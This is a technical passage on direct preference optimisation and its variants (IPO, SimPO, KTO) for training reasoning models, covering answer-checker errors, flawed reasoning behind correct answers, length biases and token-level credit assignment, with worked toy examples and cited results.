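The DPO loss does not stop the policy at a gap of 1, whereas reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 would, because the KL penalty there outweighs any further gain in reward.

Azar, Guo and colleagues (2023) analysed this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. For any $\beta$, the loss approaches its lowest value only as B's probability goes to zero, so $\beta$ no longer limits how far the policy ends up from the reference model. A larger $\beta$ still means that a smaller change in probabilities produces a given gap. In practice, the learning rate and the number of training steps determine where the policy stops. Human labels do not fully avoid the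 problem, because when each pair appears in the data only once, no opposing label limits its gap.

Giving wrong solutions no probability is a reasonable aim when the checker is right. The danger is that other behaviour also changes during training, since the KL penalty also served to keep the text coherent and varied. The labels do not determine how the correct solutions should share the probability. A policy that gives C 99.9% fits the labels as well as one that keeps the original ratio between the correct solutions, as long as both make B far less likely than A.

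Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Multiplying the target by $\beta$ gives a gap in implicit reward of one half, because IPO maximises the probability of winning a comparison rather than a Bradley-Terry reward. If the opponent is equally likely to be either solution in the pair, and a solution's tie with itself counts as half a win, the correct solution wins 75% of the time and the incorrect one 25%, a difference of one half. In the egg example, IPO leaves B with a probability of 0.136 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.003 at $\beta=0.1$, so the outcome again depends on $\beta$.

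IPO's finite target does not by itself produce a better model. In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on logic questions from LogiQA-v2. The fine-tuned model answered 45.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 53.1% after DPO and 44.5% after IPO. This is a single comparison on a 2023 model, and both losses' results depend on tuning.

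Answer checkers make mistakes, but not the kind the Bradley-Terry model describes. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers wrong or physically defective. In text-to-SQL, Liu and colleagues note that a correct query can time out and count as wrong, and a wrong query can return the right records by chance if the database is small. Bradley-Terry errors vary from one comparison to the next and become rarer as the reward difference grows, whereas a faulty answer key produces the same wrong label for every pair, so collecting more samples does not average the error out.

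### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Chosen solutions can be as unsound as C in the egg example. How often this happens depends on the model, the problems and how errors are defined.

Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write step-numbered solutions to 79 of the physics questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author resolved disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. Most of these errors did little damage:

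| Type of error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an exploratory branch, or repaired later | 8 |
| In a supplementary claim | 7 |
| Numerical or algebraic, without effect on the answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

One of the last two solutions had to count the eigenvalues below 14 in a physical model. It wrongly assumed that the non-zero eigenvalues come in identical pairs. The relevant two are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was correct.

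Weaker models have more serious failures. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after reinforcement learning on answer correctness. Annotators sorted its solutions that had correct answers but flawed reasoning into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. They found a "miracle step" in 21 cases, where the correct result appears after disconnected or invalid steps.

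To find out where these results come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and examined its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types of flaw. They consider memorised answers a likely contributor. If so, some solutions are labelled "chosen" because the model had already memorised the answer, and the reasoning they present had little to do with reaching it.

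They also tested larger models on 32 questions for which every correct answer from the small model relied on flawed reasoning. They found flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 GPT-5 solutions and 12 of 25 o4-mini solutions. Because they chose the questions for this flaw, the figures are not general error rates.

In an earlier comparison with human annotators, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that correct answers with flawed reasoning were more common on harder benchmarks. Specialisation mattered more than size, as a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had a lower rate of such answers than the general-purpose Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

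Rates from different sources are hard to compare because the definitions differ. Wang and colleagues let annotators overlook minor errors that didn't affect the answer, whereas Yeadon and colleagues counted any false claim. The instructions for a language-model judge in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) are stricter still and count skipped steps as flaws.

Constructing preference pairs can raise the share of flawed solutions among those chosen. Suppose a model solves one problem in 15 of 16 attempts, always with sound reasoning, and another in only 1 of 16, where flawed reasoning happened to reach the right answer. Across both problems, 1 of the 16 correct solutions is flawed (about 6%). If each problem contributes one pair, half of the chosen solutions are flawed. Because flawed reasoning is more common on hard problems, its share among chosen solutions may well exceed its share among all correct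 samples.

### Length, style and authorship

The DPO loss falls whenever the policy makes the chosen texts more likely relative to the rejected ones, whatever feature of the texts makes this possible. If the chosen solutions in a dataset average 300 tokens and the rejected ones 500, the policy can lower the loss by learning to stop sooner, without getting better at arithmetic. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, list length and style among the shortcuts that models exploit this way.

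*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes reasoning models for Cantonese, provides a clear example. The rule for selecting preference pairs required the chosen response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one, and it gave no credit for following formatting instructions. On multiple-choice tests that asked for the letter alone, the share of bare-letter answers fell from 70% before DPO to 10% after. In the section on Hong Kong law, the larger model's score dropped from 89.29 to 77.38 because 29 of its 84 responses no longer began with a letter for the grading program to read. The model had learned from the pairs to write at length, even when the instructions asked for a single letter.

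Length was a poor indicator of quality in this project. Cheng and colleagues generated half of the candidate responses with an extra instruction to be extremely detailed, expecting these to be better. A judge model preferred the responses written without the instruction, which, for the smaller model, won 54.2% of the comparisons and lost 19.9%.

If a strong model writes every chosen solution and a weak one writes every rejected solution, the policy can also fit the labels by making the strong model's phrasing more likely. Delta learning, which the Olmo 3 developers used, carries this risk whenever the two responses come from different models. Sampling both solutions from the policy before DPO training removes the difference in authorship, but not any difference in length between correct and incorrect attempts.

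#### What length normalisation gives up

Some losses counter the effect of length by averaging over tokens. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced a well-known one in *SimPO*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a solution, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen solution's reward should exceed the rejected solution's. SimPO has no reference model, which saves memory. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, which also guides generation.

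The derivation of DPO does not carry over to SimPO's loss, which has no log-ratio to the reference model and so no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Suppose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with equal rewards for A and C. DPO's optimum keeps the probabilities of A and C in the reference model's ratio of 5 to 2. Under SimPO, solutions with equal rewards end up with equal average log-probabilities per token, so A and C become equally likely because they have the same number of tokens.

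Another variant keeps the reference model but divides each log-ratio by the length of the solution. Its best policy has the form

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{|y|\,(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}$$

where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two correct solutions of 100 and 200 tokens with the same $r$, the factor for the longer one is the square of the factor for the shorter one. DPO's own optimum multiplies both by the same factor. The derivation is therefore already neutral about length, and the bias enters through the data and through training that stops short of the optimum. Normalisation can reduce the influence of long texts on the gradient, but it changes which policy is optimal.

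### Pairs with and without written reasoning

A checker that labels pairs of SQL queries can give the same labels to pairs of worked solutions that end in those queries. Liu and colleagues used this to examine what the reasoning itself contributes to DPO. They trained ten open models, with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, in two ways. In one condition, the models learned to write only the query, which averaged 44 tokens. In the other, they learned to write out a chain of thought first, for an average of 404 tokens. GPT-4o-mini had written these chains of thought after being given the reference query. In both conditions, the models went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on pairs drawn from their own outputs.

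Without reasoning, DPO lowered accuracy on Bird for six of the ten models when they always chose the most likely next token. The changes ranged from −1.3 to +0.8 points. With reasoning, all ten improved, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. These are the accuracies for five of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Query only, before DPO | Query only, after DPO | With reasoning, before DPO | With reasoning, after DPO |
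|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 59.8 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.3 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 57.0 | 55.7 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| CodeS 7B | 56.8 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 |

When the models sampled their outputs at random, DPO helped slightly, by 0.3 to 1.9 points, even without reasoning. It made correct queries more common among the samples, but in most models it did not improve the single most likely query.

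The query-only models also drifted as one would expect with noise-free labels. During DPO training of the query-only Qwen2.5 7B, the average implicit reward of the model's own outputs kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%, whereas with reasoning it fell from 7.6% to 5.1%. Even with $\beta$ doubled to 0.2, the query-only model's accuracy was 57.8%, below the 58.8% it had before DPO. These results fit the analysis of Azar and colleagues, although the experiment did not vary the noise in the labels.

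The advantage could come from the extra training data rather than the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 solutions per question, so the reasoning condition had 16 times as many fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning on the chains of thought could also have transferred some of GPT-4o-mini's ability. To test for this transfer, Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5 models of various sizes and trained Qwen2.5 7B on their output. With chains of thought from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO raised accuracy from 40.9% to 59.1%.

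An 18-point gain from such a weak source is evidence against the idea that DPO needs a strong teacher. But the final accuracy of 59.1% is almost exactly what the query-only model reached, so most of the gain made up for poor fine-tuning. With the 7-billion and 32-billion models as sources, final accuracy was 60.6% and 62.5%, so the quality of the reasoning still mattered after DPO, though less than before it. No condition added equally long text without reasoning, so the results do not separate the effect of reasoning from that of length. Liu and colleagues also chose the checkpoints for DPO by accuracy on the same development set they used to report results, so differences of a few tenths of a point are uninformative. The contrast across all ten models is much harder to attribute to chance.

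### Labels on single solutions

A checker marks each solution separately as correct or incorrect, and turning two of these verdicts into a preference discards some information. Some losses use the verdicts directly. They do not need both a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, so they can also train the model on problems it always or never solves.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed one such loss in *KTO*, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Leaving out the adjustable weights, the loss on a solution is

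$$1-\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-z\big)\ \text{if correct},\qquad 1-\sigma\big(z-\hat r(x,y)\big)\ \text{if incorrect}$$

The reference point $z$ estimates $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, averaged over a batch of prompts. KTO therefore assumes that one threshold can separate good from bad outputs across prompts, whereas DPO only compares outputs for the same prompt.

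That assumption is awkward when problems differ in difficulty. For a problem that the reference model solves 99% of the time, the policy can raise the total probability of correct solutions by at most a factor of 1/0.99. If the probability of each correct solution rises by the same factor, its implicit reward at $\beta=0.5$ cannot exceed about 0.005. When harder problems in the batch raise $z$ to 0.05, KTO treats these solutions as losses, however good the policy is. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues on queries without reasoning, KTO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 58.8% to 59.8%, compared with 59.0% for DPO with its default settings. KTO's gain was smaller than those that came with written reasoning.

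A simpler alternative treats the implicit reward as the input to an ordinary classifier. It sets the probability that a solution is correct to $\sigma(\hat r(x,y))$ and minimises the cross-entropy:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)\big)\ \text{if correct},\qquad -\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat r(x,y))\big)\ \text{if incorrect}$$

This drops the Bradley-Terry assumption about comparisons but gives the level of the reward a meaning it did not have in DPO. An implicit reward of zero must now mean that the solution has an even chance of being correct.

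The probabilities of all solutions must add up to 1, which limits how well the implicit reward can classify solutions as correct. In the egg example, the policy can at best move all of B's probability to A and C. If it keeps their ratio, both then have an implicit reward of 0.5 × log(1/0.7), or 0.18, and the classifier considers each of them only 54% likely to be correct. DPO avoids this limit because a very low reward for B is enough to create a wide gap. With real problems, the rewards of correct solutions can rise further, since the sampled solutions make up a tiny part of the reference distribution. But the limit applies again if the classifier must work for all correct solutions, including those outside the training data. Adding a separate estimate of $\beta\log Z(x)$ for each prompt would remove it. A later section covers how well unpaired losses work for scoring individual steps.

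### When the judge reads the reasoning

DPO changes the probabilities of tokens throughout both solutions, even if the checker tested only the final number. When A is chosen over B, the gradient terms for their shared beginning cancel, leaving only the contrast between 31 and 30. When C is chosen over B, the first numbers also differ, so training raises the probability of 35 and lowers that of 36, although 36 is the correct product.

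The same effect appears in the exact solution. With $\beta=0.5$ and a reward for the final answer alone, the best policy writes 36 as the first product with probability 0.73, down from 0.8 in the reference model. The reference model makes mistakes after 36 but never after 35, so moving probability to 35 increases the share of correct answers.

Suppose instead that a judge reads the steps and gives A a score of 1, C a score of 0.5 for a right answer with bad reasoning, and B a score of 0. With the same $\beta$, the best policy has these probabilities:

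| | A | B | C | 36 as the first product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Reward for the answer | 0.675 | 0.055 | 0.270 | 0.73 |
| Reward for answer and reasoning | 0.814 | 0.066 | 0.120 | 0.88 |

An answer-only reward is the same for all correct solutions, so any change in their relative probabilities is a side effect of training. When a judge scores the reasoning, changing those probabilities becomes part of the objective.

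Cheng and colleagues used labels of this kind to fix an 8-billion-parameter model that, after supervised fine-tuning, left its reasoning section empty in 64.5% of outputs. They had a judge model score the completeness and language of the reasoning as well as the response, then combined these scores with the lengths to build DPO pairs. After DPO training, the model filled in its reasoning for all eight test prompts. Its average benchmark score rose from 48.99 to 59.18, recovering about half of what it had lost in supervised fine-tuning.

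Graded scores can also distinguish two solutions with the same verdict. Mohsin and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter judge rate correctness, efficiency and coherence, and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. They prove that, at DPO's optimum, differences in implicit reward equal differences in this score. The proof assumes that labels are drawn at random with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to those score differences. But their pairs always list the higher-scoring solution as chosen. Unless training also includes some pairs in the opposite direction or uses fractional labels, the differences in implicit reward can grow without limit, as they can with labels from an answer checker.

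Jiao and colleagues added pairs of two correct solutions, ranked by a process reward model. Accuracy on LogiQA-v2 was 55.5% with these pairs and 53.1% without them. The process reward model was trained on how often the policy reached the right answer when it continued from an intermediate point, not on anyone's judgement of the reasoning. In the egg example, continuations from 36 succeed 62.5% of the time and continuations from 35 always succeed, so this method would rank C above A. The example is extreme, but it shows that scoring steps can have the same weakness as checking answers.

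The best evidence that judging the reasoning can reduce flawed solutions comes from reinforcement learning, not DPO. Mang and colleagues replaced the reward for correct answers with scores from a model that checks the whole solution against a rubric for the problem. The share of AIME 2024 competition problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps became 71% less frequent.

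All of this requires a judge that can recognise bad reasoning behind a right answer, and many current models struggle to do so. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as judges of their physics solutions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions a judge flags and the share of sound solutions it passes. On solutions with correct answers, the judges averaged 0.586, where guessing gives 0.5. A judge must make this same distinction to rank A above C, although the problems in this test were unusually hard and most of the errors were harmless.

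Giving the judges the correct answer raised the average only to 0.597. They became more likely to accept any solution whose answer matched, whether or not the reasoning was sound. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the certified correct one, the share of these flawed solutions that judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer. Without a reference answer, judges had located the first error exactly in many of these solutions, but in 55% of those cases they now passed the solution. A developer who gives the judge an answer key may therefore get labels that largely reflect whether the final answer matches.

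## The reward DPO assigns to each token

The log-probability of a solution is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Each term belongs to one token, and computing it requires only the policy and the reference model. If these terms showed which tokens made a solution succeed or fail, DPO would solve the credit assignment problem using only labels on whole solutions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, suggests that preference training may provide credit assignment as a by-product.

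The original derivation of DPO treats a whole solution as a single action, so it gives no meaning to the terms for individual tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the same loss in *From r to Q*, treating each token as a separate action.

### The derivation with tokens as actions

Let the state $s_t$ be the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens of the solution, and the action $a_t$ the next token. Appending the token gives the next state, and nothing else influences it. Each token earns a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the reward of a solution is the sum over its tokens. An answer checker fits this description if every token earns 0 except the last, which earns 1 when the answer is right. The KL penalty also splits into one term per token, so the objective is the familiar one in new notation:

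$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right]$$

The best next token depends on what can follow it. The soft value $V^*(s)$ is the most that the objective can still yield from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ describes what is attainable once the model has written token $a$ there. Both count the KL penalty, which is why they are called soft. The soft Bellman equation connects them:

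$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

A finished solution has a value of 0. The middle term is the reference model's share of the KL penalty. The policy's share, $-\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$, enters when the policy chooses its probabilities at a state, where it maximises the sum over tokens of $\pi(a\mid s)\,[Q^*(s,a)-\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)]$. This has the same form as the earlier problem of choosing probabilities for whole solutions, and so has the same kind of answer:

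$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

In principle one could compute all these quantities by starting at the ends of all possible solutions and working backwards. DPO does not need them. Taking the logarithm of $\pi^*$ and inserting the Bellman equation gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

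When one adds this up over a solution, the value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value of the prompt remains:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_0)$$

$V^*(s_0)$ is the same quantity as $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the original derivation. Both solutions in a pair start from the same prompt, so this quantity cancels and the Bradley-Terry model gives the same DPO loss. The token-level derivation therefore leaves the training procedure unchanged, but it lets us interpret each term of the sum as the token's reward plus the change in value that the token causes.

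### Step scores in the egg problem

In the egg example with $\beta=0.5$ and a reward of 1 for a right answer, the soft value of a state is $0.5\log(p\,e^2+1-p)$, where $p$ is the reference model's chance of reaching the right answer from there. $p$ is 0.7 at the prompt, 0.625 after "3×12=36" and 1 after "3×12=35", which gives soft values of 0.850, 0.804 and 1. These values determine the optimal policy's log-ratio for each number the model writes. Every other symbol has probability 1 under both models, so its log-ratio is zero.

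| Number written | Reward | Value before | Value after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 as the first product | 0 | 0.850 | 0.804 | −0.046 |
| 35 as the first product | 0 | 0.850 | 1 | +0.150 |
| 31 after 36 | 1 | 0.804 | 0 | +0.196 |
| 30 after 36 | 0 | 0.804 | 0 | −0.804 |
| 31 after 35 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scores add up to the implicit rewards of the three solutions, 0.15 for A and C and −0.85 for B. But the true statement 3×12=36 has a negative score and the false statement 3×12=35 has a positive one, because 35 always leads to 31 in this toy example. As with the answer-only reward seen earlier, the score measures how much a step improves the chance of a right answer, whether or not the step is true.

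With most real models, a false product would usually lower the chance of reaching 31. If the reference model reached 31 only 10% of the time after writing 35, then 35 would score −0.485 and 36 would score +0.072. A step's score does not reflect whether the step is true when a model recovers from its errors or reaches the answer by some route other than the written reasoning, such as memory.

In reinforcement learning, a quantity of this kind is called an advantage. It compares what is attainable after an action with what was attainable before it. The log-ratio equals $Q^*-V^*$ only if $Q^*$ omits the term $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues include this term, so their $Q^*-V^*$ equals $\beta\log\pi^*$. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* leaves it out and says that the log-ratio corresponds to a soft Q-value, but its formula for $Q^*$ also contains $\beta\log Z(s_t)$,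 the value of the current state. This value is the same for all candidates at one position, so the log-ratio ranks them correctly, but the value differs between positions. For example, the 31 in solution A and the 31 in solution C both have a Q-value of 1 in the survey's version, but the log-ratio gives them scores of 0.196 and 0.

The scores also depend on $\beta$. With a very large $\beta$, the soft value of a state approaches the reference model's success rate from that state, and with a small $\beta$ it approaches the best reward still reachable. At $\beta=0.1$, a step that cuts the success rate from 70% to 7% lowers the soft value by only 0.23, while a step that makes a right answer impossible lowers it by 0.96. If training has come close to the optimum, log-ratios from a model trained with a small $\beta$ should therefore penalise fatal errors heavily and setbacks lightly.

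### Different token rewards with the same totals

The log-ratio is one of many ways to divide a solution's reward among its tokens. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and define

$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential-based shaping. If $\Phi$ is zero for finished solutions, the potentials cancel along a solution as the values did, and the total changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for both solutions in a pair. So $r$ and $r'$ predict the same preferences. They also have the same optimal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues trace this result to a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. DPO's log-ratio is the original reward shaped with the potential $V^*$.

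In the egg problem, a potential of 1 after "3×12=36" and 0 everywhere else turns the outcome reward into a reward for getting the first product right. Writing 36 then earns 1 and writing 35 earns 0. For the last number, 31 earns 0 after 36 and 1 after 35, while 30 earns −1 after 36. The totals for A, B and C are still 1, 0 and 1. No comparison between whole solutions could show whether the "real" reward for 36 is positive, as it is here, or slightly negative, as it is in the log-ratio.

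Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of token-level rewards related by shaping contains one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This extends the representation theorem of the original DPO paper from whole solutions to tokens. The log-ratio form can therefore express the preferences and the optimal policy of any token-level reward, but the log-ratio need not equal the reward from which the preferences arose. The log-ratio is the only member of its class for which the policy's next-token probabilities add up to 1 in every state.

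They also show that any language model is the optimal soft Q-function of some reward. Given the model's logits (its raw scores for the next token before conversion to probabilities), one can work out a token-level reward under which these logits would be optimal. This holds for a randomly initialised network as well as for a trained one, so it is not evidence that training has put useful credit into the log-ratios. A model's probabilities also do not determine $Q^*$, because adding the same constant to all logits at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged but shifts $Q^*$ and $V^*$. This shift amounts to another choice of potential.

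### How labels on whole solutions reach single tokens

DPO's gradient gives every token in a pair the same weight, positive in the chosen solution and negative in the rejected one. Any finer differences in credit between tokens have to come from averaging over many pairs. If a developer draws 100 pairs of solutions to the egg problem from the reference model, on average 30 will consist of A and B, 12 will consist of C and B, and the checker will discard the rest. The number 36 then appears as the first product in 30 chosen and 42 rejected solutions, while 35 appears in 12 chosen solutions and no rejected ones. All pairs have equal weight at the start of training, so the overall push is against 36 and in favour of 35, which matches the signs in the table of exact scores.

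If the data determined the relative reward of every possible solution, no freedom would remain. The optimum would be a single distribution over solutions, and each such distribution has only one set of next-token probabilities. Real datasets contain a handful of solutions per problem, and a pair constrains only the difference between two sums. For example, suppose the only pair has C as the chosen solution and B as the rejected one, and training stops when the gap in implicit reward reaches 1. The policy could get there by changing only the first number or only the second:

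| | Probability of 36 first | Probability of 30 after 36 | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.80 | 0.375 | 70% |
| Only the first number changes | 0.35 | 0.375 | 87% |
| Only the second number changes | 0.80 | 0.051 | 96% |

Both changes give the same loss on this pair, although one assigns the whole penalty to the correct product 36 and the other assigns it to the wrong subtraction. Adding pairs of A and B would help because they isolate the second number. If the margin of A over B also had to be exactly 1, only the optimal policy from the original derivation would satisfy both conditions.

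When the preference pairs don't determine how the reward is split among tokens, the learning process does. If each position had its own freely adjustable logits, the first gradient step on the pair of C and B would shift the log-odds between 35 and 36 by 1.6 times as much as those between 31 and 30. A neural network uses the same parameters for all positions and all problems. If wrong multiplications occur mainly in rejected solutions elsewhere in the data, the network may learn to make them less probable in general, and this can outweigh the misleading update from one pair. Token credit can therefore be better than the labels on a single problem would allow, but how much better depends on the dataset and the network and has to be measured.

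#### Shared and reworded beginnings

As noted earlier, the terms for the shared beginning of A and B cancel. The terms for any identical prefix cancel exactly, because both solutions have the same log-ratios there under any policy.

The cancellation stops at the first token that differs. Suppose B began with "12×3=36" instead of "3×12=36". The two beginnings state the same fact in different tokens, so DPO raises the probability of one wording and lowers that of the other. Even identical text later on no longer cancels, because it follows a different beginning and so has different probabilities.

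Over many pairs, wording unrelated to correctness should appear about equally often in chosen and rejected solutions, so the updates that raise and lower its probability should roughly balance. With one pair per problem, they can balance only across problems, which again relies on the network treating the wording similarly in each one. This issue affects most of the text in a typical pair, since two independently sampled solutions of several hundred tokens are likely to diverge early. Developers can avoid it by building pairs that share a long prefix and differ only in what follows, which is the idea behind step-level preferences.

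### Evidence from trained models

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether useful token credit arises in practice, using Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position. They took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position. The implicit reward changed mainly at the tokens containing the two errors and hardly changed for the surrounding words. Two further examples, one with an invented knee injury and one with an invented iPhone, gave similar results.

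These examples show that token credit can emerge from labels on whole texts. But they are favourable cases, since Rafailov and colleagues planted conspicuous errors in otherwise identical summaries, and they did not measure how often the method finds errors. Reasoning also differs from these examples because the consequences of a step depend on later steps, whereas a false fact in a summary is wrong whatever follows it. Rafailov and colleagues describe the observations as qualitative and call for larger studies.

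Their second test used beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. By the derivation above, the text with the highest KL-penalised reward, including the value of the state where the search stops, is also the most probable text under the optimal policy. Searching with a DPO model's probabilities should therefore improve its outputs. On 256 held-out posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five candidates instead of one raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. Larger numbers of candidates made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate.

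Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimisation of a learned reward. The initial gain fits their theory, but they compared only DPO models with different values of $\beta$. They did not run the same search on the reference model, so we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the implicit reward and how much from beam search itself. Both tests date from 2024 and concern summaries, not reasoning.

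#### Token rewards on mathematics problems

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a less favourable example from GSM8K in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*. They coloured the tokens of a right and a wrong solution by their DPO log-ratios. In both solutions, the largest rewards tended to fall on line breaks, while amounts that mattered for the calculation, such as $7 and $133, stood out little. Line breaks may be more relevant than they look, since a model decides there whether and how to begin another step. But large positive rewards on line breaks in both solutions do not help to locate the error.

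Chen and colleagues chose the example to motivate their competing method, Q-RM. It trains a separate model to score tokens, so that the scores do not also have to serve as probabilities for generating text. The more informative part of their work is a test of whether token rewards can train a policy. They built reward models from Llama 3 70B using about 45,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions for GSM8K and 95,000 for MATH. They then used these models to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with PPO or with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives accuracy in per cent with one attempt per problem.

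| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 63.08 | 27.57 |
| Ordinary DPO | 68.16 | 29.80 |
| PPO, outcome reward model | 66.26 | 27.22 |
| PPO, DPO token rewards | 68.67 | 27.39 |
| PPO, Q-RM token rewards | 72.23 | 32.95 |
| REINFORCE, outcome reward model | 67.55 | 29.60 |
| REINFORCE, DPO token rewards | 68.54 | 26.55 |
| REINFORCE, Q-RM token rewards | 72.10 | 34.45 |

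On GSM8K, training with DPO's token rewards worked somewhat better than training with a single score for the whole solution. On MATH, the token rewards barely helped with PPO and made results worse with REINFORCE. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, the DPO reward model was better than Q-RM at giving the chosen solution the higher total reward, but training with Q-RM produced the better policy. One would expect this if whole-solution labels determine the total reward well but its division among tokens poorly.

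The PPO runs are not a clean test of the theory because Chen and colleagues discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per token. A reward on the last token therefore has only 12% of its weight 20 tokens earlier and practically none 100 tokens earlier. This favours any reward given at every token over one given only at the end. Discounting also prevents the value terms in the DPO log-ratio from cancelling along a solution, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged no longer applies.

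*Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) measures the importance of tokens without log-ratios, by masking parts of a reasoning trace and recording how much the probability of the right answer falls. On GSM8K, chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the critical parts as elsewhere, and 3.5% of the parts were distractors that made the right answer less likely. Giving more weight to important tokens during reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points, while reversing the weights lowered it. The experiments did not involve DPO, but they suggest that useful credit in such problems should concentrate on calculations, a pattern the line-break example does not show.

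### How token rewards change during training

The log-ratios all start at zero and change during training. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) tracked them while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO on 2,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They recorded token rewards on 200 examples at 15 points during the run and compared the 20% of tokens with the largest rewards, positive or negative. Only 56% of these tokens were the same early and late in training. Two unrelated selections would share about 20%, so the early rewards partly predicted the final ones, but much of the ranking changed.

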